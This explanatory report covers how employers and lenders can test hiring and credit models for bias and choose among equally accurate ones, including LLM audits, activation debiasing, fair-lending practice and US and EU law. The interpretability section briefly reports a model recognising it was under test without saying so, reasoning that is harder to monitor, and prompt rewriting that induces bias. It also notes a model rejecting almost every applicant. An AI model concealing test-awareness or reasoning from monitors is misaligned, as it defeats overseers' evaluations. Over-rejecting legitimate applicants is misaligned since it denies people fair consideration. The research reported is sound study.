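GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the only model in Gao and colleagues' study that significantly favoured White names or men. The newer models either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points, and most favoured women by up to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap on either measure. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one version applies to the next. A gap that favours a group employers have historically disadvantaged still matters, because the model is treating identical applicants differently.

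The size and direction of a gap can also depend on what the model produces. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Part of this gap came from the descriptions of the applicant, which used terms such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it made up between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An employer that uses a model both to screen applicants and to suggest pay needs to test both outputs.

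Asking a model to choose between two applicants in one request can falsely suggest discrimination. Across 41,717 such comparisons, *Beyond the Name* found a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would normally suggest severe discrimination, but the test's format and the order of the applicants had produced it. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5, reports that such effects can be about as large as those of demographics. Some of its prompts showed one profile under four names, which makes the purpose of the test obvious. Others also varied the applicants' qualifications so that no single prompt looked like a test, and balanced them across groups so that the researchers could still measure the effect of race. An employer can run its main test with one applicant per request and add a disguised version as a check.

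### Realistic prompts and an internal correction

Gao and colleagues used a short prompt with a one-word answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that results from simple prompts may not hold in practice. They took setups in which an instruction not to discriminate had nearly eliminated bias, and added either details of a company's name, location and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. The race gap for Mistral Small 24B, for example, rose from 2 points to 11.

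When GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given Meta's company description and answered yes or no, their race gaps were between 6 and 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) Phrases about diversity in Meta's description might have explained the direction of the bias, but it persisted after the researchers deleted them. Some models also favoured applicants whose résumés mentioned a historically Black college instead of a mostly white one.

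Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model mentioned race or gender. They then looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and again found no mention of either.

They also tried to correct the bias inside the model. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. At each layer of the model, the researchers calculated the average activations for text about each of two groups, such as men and women. The difference between the averages gives a direction u, which they scaled to length one. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

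v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

where v·u is the activation's position along u and m is the midpoint. If the men's average position is 4 and the women's is 2, the midpoint is 3, and every activation moves to 3 along that direction while the rest of it stays the same.

On four open models, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case, and usually to less than one. It also worked when the only signal was a college, although the researchers had found the directions using names and explicit descriptions. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

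This is the best evidence here that internal methods can improve a decision. But MMLU doesn't measure how well a model selects applicants, so an employer would have to repeat the accuracy and paired tests on the corrected model. The employer would also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as an online service rarely give. The correction may not work for other tasks either. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) used a related method on models that make recommendations. The method reduced the internal gender signal, but the recommendations for men and women did not become correspondingly more alike, and in some cases they diverged further.

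### Reading a model's internal activity

A model can encode information about race even when its decisions show no racial gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. Approval rates were equal, but the difference in activations between the two groups grew through most of the model's layers. Adding a multiple of that difference to the model's activations for an application reversed nearly all decisions in some tests. The effect was much stronger in one direction than the other, and the stronger direction was the opposite one in Qwen2.5-14B.

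These experiments show that the information can affect decisions, but not that it normally does, because the researchers added between five and 40 times the average difference, far more than a change of name produces. Of more practical concern are their findings that an automated attacker could rewrite the prompt to create bias without asking for it, and that retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's parameters had a similar effect. An employer that customises a model should therefore repeat the paired test afterwards. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise found that internal signals that influence hiring differed between groups when hiring rates did not.

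Other tools translate activations into text. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a design in which one model writes a description of an activation and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. For the largest models, the reconstruction recovers 60% to 80% of the variation. Auditors used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model had recognised it was being tested, even though it had not said so in writing.

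A description can contain false statements even when it allows a good reconstruction. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) therefore checks individual claims against the original text. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that descriptions also come without any measure of confidence. In their tests, the tool gave more accurate results when it scored each answer on a list prepared in advance. Even correctly finding that a model has registered an applicant's sex wouldn't show that this affected the decision.

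AI companies are putting more effort into practical uses of these methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and Anthropic's team described a similar one in December 2026. One reason, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now monitors its models in production using readings of their internal activity, but Lindsey says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The monitors are meant to catch misaligned behaviour, so they aren't evidence that a model treats applicants equally.

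### Which evidence should decide

An employer choosing between two language models with equal task scores should compare their results on paired tests under deployment conditions and their selection rates on real past applicants. The employer needs both because a model may treat men's and women's names identically and still reject anyone with a career break, which would exclude more women than men.

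A model's stated reasons should prompt further tests. If they mention a women's college, the employer can swap the college and count how many decisions change. Reasoning that openly counts an applicant's race for or against them is more serious. In admissions, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes cited an applicant's background as adding diversity. An employer should find and remove the cause of such reasoning before deploying the model, even if the measured gap is small, because the text is a written record that the model may have relied on race.

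The employer should also follow up internal readings with more paired tests, using different prompts and company descriptions. If Model B has the smaller gap in all of these tests, its stronger internal signal for race is a reason to test it again whenever the employer changes the prompt or the vendor updates the model, but not a sufficient reason to choose Model A.

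## Making, recording and defending the choice

An organisation may now have group gaps, flip tests, results on outside data and tested explanations for every candidate model, and these may favour different models. If it decides how to weigh them after seeing the results, it can justify almost any choice, so it should decide beforehand the order in which it will apply them.

### The order of the decision

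Before testing, the organisation writes down its fixed rules, its tolerance, its fairness measure and the smallest difference in that measure that would matter. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Exclude every candidate that breaks a fixed rule. A US lender would exclude models that use a protected column, which the flip test detects, and models whose refusals it cannot explain accurately to applicants. A hospital group might exclude any model that performs below a set level at one of its sites.
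2. Compare the remaining candidates on outcomes, meaning their group gaps and their performance on data from another source. If one is better by more than the sampling error, choose it.
3. If several are still tied, use explanations that have passed their tests to find out what each model relies on. Prefer the model whose main inputs have a stable link to the outcome and reveal least about protected groups. Confirm the difference by changing those inputs and running the models again.
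4. If nothing separates the candidates, take the one that is easiest to read or cheapest to maintain, and record that the choice between them was arbitrary.
5. Measure the chosen model once on data that played no part in the choice.

The organisation considers outcomes before explanations because explanations are less certain evidence. In this order, it could choose a model that does well on every outcome but relies on a shortcut. To prevent this, anyone who sees something suspicious in an explanation should be able to ask for a direct test at any stage. If the test confirms the fault, the organisation treats it as a breach of a fixed rule.

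In the three-model lending example, the lender excludes Model 3 at step 1 because it uses group membership. Model 1 then beats Model 2 at step 2. The sample has only 50 applicants per group, but the two models' gaps in approval rate differ by 36 percentage points, which is more than the margin of error of about 26 points if we treat their sampling errors as independent.

The lender therefore chooses Model 1 without needing an explanation. It would need one if a fourth model matched Model 1 on errors and approval rates but relied partly on the hour when people applied. An attribution could alert the lender to this, and changing the hour would confirm it.

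### How US lenders choose

US lenders have had to test their models for discrimination for decades, but they rarely discuss it in public. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations about how the work is done. (Black and one of her co-authors, Barocas, also wrote *Model Multiplicity*.)

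Everyone who worked at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. These teams usually rate each model by how directly it affects customers, and run the most thorough tests on models that approve or price loans.

Testing starts with a reviewer, who checks the list of inputs for protected features and asks whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. The team then looks for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected feature. A former regulator said that lenders often keep red, yellow and green lists of inputs. Models may not use red inputs, yellow inputs need more analysis, and green inputs have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

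These reviews can catch an obvious proxy before anyone trains a model with it. But a correlation check can miss some proxies, and neither review shows how much the finished model relies on an input. Attributions could show which yellow inputs influence the model enough to be worth testing directly.

Teams then compare outcomes, using measures such as the adverse impact ratio and the standardised gap. Most of this testing covers only race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics. One lawyer's institution compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historical difference. A model can pass such a test even when an equally accurate one has a much smaller gap.

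If a model fails, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most interviewees described a drop-one search, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few described training thousands of candidates with different designs and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. The former regulator said that dropping or changing inputs "tends to be as far as companies go".

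Several engineers thought drop-one searches were inadequate for complex models, and FinRegLab's comparison with automated searches supports their view. One engineer's firm had switched to adversarial debiasing and found it far more effective. But a lender may not need thousands of candidate models, because repeated retraining soon stops helping. Varying the inputs, settings and class of model is probably more useful than producing many versions of one design.

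### Disputes over small losses

Fair-lending teams often found alternative models that their colleagues would not accept. Few firms had a set tolerance for lost performance, so risk managers and fair-lending staff argued about each case. One vendor had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Another described modellers who rejected a model with a KS statistic of 0.49 because the original model scored 0.50. The KS statistic measures how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The former regulator knew of several "0 change" companies, which accepted no loss of performance and justified this by their interest in profit.

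A difference of 0.000001 in AUC is far smaller than the sampling error of any realistic test set, so it can't show that one model is better. A difference of 0.01 in KS may be real and may cost money, depending on the size of the test set and the loan book. The vendor who described the KS case also pointed out that some lenders let a deployed model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, but won't accept a similar loss to narrow a gap between groups. A lender could use the decline it already tolerates as a starting point for deciding how much performance it will give up when choosing between models.

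### Keeping modellers away from protected data

Many lenders don't let the people who build a model see applicants' race or sex. A separate team holds that data and runs the tests. Lenders do this to prevent disparate treatment by ensuring that nobody can put race into a model.

At some firms the modellers cannot see the test results either. One engineer said that if a model failed, the modellers "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong, and then had to send each new attempt back to the testing team. This may have worked when models were small and quick to rebuild, but several interviewees found it a serious obstacle with larger ones. One engineer left a company partly because of it.

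Some lenders have relaxed the separation. At one, modellers can use an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race or ethnicity. The lender limits the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could start to work out the demographic data from the scores. Fewer runs also make it less likely that the best score is due to luck.

This compromise is better than complete separation because it gives modellers the information they need to improve a model, while the testing team can still make the final measurement on data the tool has never used.

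Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and participants may have described their employers' practices too favourably. The interviews also took place before the CFPB changed its rule on disparate impact. Participants said that regular examinations by regulators motivated the work more than the threat of lawsuits, and one lawyer said that the firm would not do the reviews without the legal risk. If that is typical, some lenders have probably cut back on reviews since the rule changed.

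### Who should decide

At the lenders in the study, business executives choose the model, with advice from fair-lending staff. An executive may reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. It makes sense for an executive to make the final decision, because the choice affects profit, legal risk and the treatment of applicants, and one person should answer for all three. The danger is that the executive can see a particular alternative before deciding how much lost performance is too much.

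A better arrangement is for risk managers and fair-lending staff to agree on the tolerance before anyone trains the candidates, and for the executive to approve it. The fair-lending team then works through the steps and recommends a model. The executive can overrule the recommendation, but only with written reasons. Modellers and vendors should supply evidence and answer questions but not decide, because they have an interest in their own models.

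### What to record

Lenders already write a memo to justify deploying a model with a disparate impact. According to one vendor in the study, the memo describes the model, lists its inputs, and reports its performance and test results. It also states whether the lender found viable alternatives and, if so, why it did or did not adopt them.

For a choice among equally accurate models, the record should also include:

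- the tolerance, fairness measure and fixed rules, with the date on which the organisation set them
- how many models it trained, how they differed and why it stopped
- the results for every candidate that met the tolerance, including the rejected ones
- the method, settings and reference group behind each explanation, and whether the explanation passed its tests
- any choice that changed after reviewers saw an explanation, and the direct test that confirmed or refuted their reason
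- who recommended the model, who approved it and who disagreed.

For the three-model example, the core of the record would be short.

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Deploy | No decisions change in the flip test; adverse impact ratio of 0.89 |
| Model 2 | Reject at step 2 | Same number of errors as Model 1, but a ratio of 0.45 |
| Model 3 | Exclude at step 1 | Uses group membership; four decisions change in the flip test |

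The lender should also note that Model 3 had the highest ratio, 0.96. Someone who later finds that figure in the files will want to know why the lender did not choose the model with the most equal approval rates.

A company can write a thorough memo without searching seriously. One engineer told Black and colleagues that many institutions want "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. The dates matter because a tolerance dated before the results is harder to fake than a justification written afterwards.

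Records also carry a risk. One lawyer in the study said that testing without a legal requirement to do so can increase a firm's legal exposure, and a file showing that a lender rejected a fairer model could help someone suing it. But a lender with no file would have trouble proving that it had a legitimate reason for its choice. A lender should take legal advice on how to keep the records before testing begins.

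### US law in December 2026

The CFPB's new rule amending Regulation B, which implements ECOA, took effect on July 21, 2026. Under the old official commentary, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The CFPB deleted that passage. The new commentary covers neutral criteria only if they function as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis.

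Disparate treatment remains unlawful, so a lender still may not use race as an input or deliberately use postcode as a substitute for it. Lenders asked the CFPB whether they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance, but the agency said such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. They also asked it to confirm that a statistical gap alone does not prove disparate treatment, and it left that question to the courts.

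Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington on May 27. Public Citizen, which helps represent them, describes both companies as fair-lending compliance firms on its page *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. SolasAI also took part in FinRegLab's experiment. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on October 29.

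Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. Private plaintiffs can still argue that ECOA allows such claims, but they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a guide for consumers' lawyers, describes the other routes that remain.

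| Law | Loans covered | Unjustified group differences without intent |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, as the CFPB now interprets it | All credit | Lawful, unless a court rejects the interpretation |
| Fair Housing Act | Mortgages and other home-related loans | Unlawful, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| State laws | Depends on the state | Unlawful in some states |

The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's decision. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair-housing law in May.

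New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group, sued to block it in September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarises the complaint. The association objects that in home lending the business must prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal existed. It also objects that a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is statistically significant. This is the plaintiff's account of the rule, and no judge had ruled on it when Romero wrote.

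If the association is right about the burden of proof, records of rejected models are especially valuable to mortgage lenders in New Jersey. A lender that trained only one model would have little evidence that no better one existed.

The rules on keeping records and on giving refused applicants the principal reasons did not change. A lender that has stopped testing for disparate impact still needs accurate explanations of individual refusals.

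### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats most models that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires the company that develops such a system to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The company may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this purpose, but only when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and subject to safeguards. EU law is therefore clearer than US law on whether developers may use protected data for testing.

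Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. The developer's technical documentation must describe the main design choices, the reasons for them and any trade-offs, so it would be a natural place to record why the developer chose one candidate model over another. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision based on such a system the right to have the organisation explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not expressly require anyone to search for the fairest of several equally accurate models.

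Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending and hiring. A company can find the date that applies to it in the current consolidated text.

### Rules about inputs and rules about outcomes

Explanations have different uses depending on what a law restricts. The ban on disparate treatment concerns inputs and intentions. The flip test checks for direct use of a protected column. Deliberate proxies are harder to identify because no attribution can measure the intentions of the people who built or chose the model. However, if an attribution shows that a model relies heavily on postcode, the lender needs a documented reason for keeping postcode.

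Under the CFPB's rule, a lender could probably defend Model 2, which decides by neighbourhood, if it had chosen neighbourhood only to predict repayment. The defence would be weaker if the lender's files showed that it knew about Model 1 and gave no reason for rejecting it, although a lender can know about a gap without intending it.

Disparate-impact law starts from outcomes, which group approval rates measure directly. Explanations become useful when the lender has to justify a gap in those rates, because they can suggest which inputs produce it and therefore need a business reason. They are much less useful for showing that no fairer model exists. In a mortgage case, Model 1 itself would be the evidence that a fairer alternative to Model 2 exists, so neither side would need an attribution to show it.

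A duty to give reasons concerns individual decisions, so an organisation can't meet it with approval rates or a flip test.

### Should companies have to search for fairer models?

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a 2024 law-review article, Black and several co-authors argue that companies using algorithms in lending, housing and employment should have a duty to look for less discriminatory ones. They reason from multiplicity that if many models predict equally well, one of them probably has a smaller gap between groups than the model a company happened to train first, so the company can't defend the larger gap as necessary for accuracy. Nobody is likely to find the fairer model without looking for it, and the company is in the best position to look because applicants and regulators seldom have its data.

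The experiments by Dai and colleagues and by Hays and colleagues support the factual part of this argument, but they don't show that a fairer model always exists.

One objection is cost. The Mortgage Bankers Association says that New Jersey's rule forces every member lending there to pay for checks on its underwriting, pricing and servicing, and that lenders active in several states may need a separate set of procedures. The CFPB says that disparate-impact liability may burden developers and users of AI models and so hinder the use of those models to expand credit. For ordinary tabular models, computing probably costs far less than staff time, legal review and validation of each serious alternative. An unlimited duty to search for alternatives would also be impossible to meet, because a company can always train another model. A stopping rule like the one Hays and colleagues propose would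 make the duty manageable.

The other main objection concerns protected data, since a company can't tell which model has the smaller racial gap without information about race. The CFPB worries that lenders who fear liability will balance their outcomes by race, which it considers constitutionally suspect. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues that the surest way to comply with New Jersey's rule is to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Opponents of the CFPB's rule replied that the agency had given no examples of lenders balancing outcomes by race. They also argued that credit differs from university admission because approving one applicant doesn't require refusing another. The second argument is weaker for a lender with a fixed amount to lend.

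The seriousness of this objection depends on how the company uses the data. A US lender can't safely use a model that takes race as an input. Methods such as adversarial debiasing use race during training, and the finished model doesn't need anyone's race, but many of the lenders' lawyers still considered this too risky. Comparing the gaps of finished models is the most cautious use. One engineer's legal department approved a search that tried different inputs and settings and used demographic data only to score the results. But a lender that picks a model because of its racial outcomes has still taken race into account, and the CFPB's reasoning could extend to that choice.

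The case for a duty is therefore strongest when a company already trains many candidate models and has reliable group records. Comparing the models' gaps between groups then takes little extra work, and every applicant still faces the same rule. The case is weaker when the company would have to collect sensitive data, use that data in training or accept a real loss of accuracy.

Even a company willing to search may not find one model that is fairest to everyone. An engineer in the lending study described having to reduce gaps across a "2 by 7 matrix" of groups, and a model that narrows one gap can widen another. A duty to search would have to let the company judge which gaps matter most, and the company should do so before it sees which model it would choose as a result.
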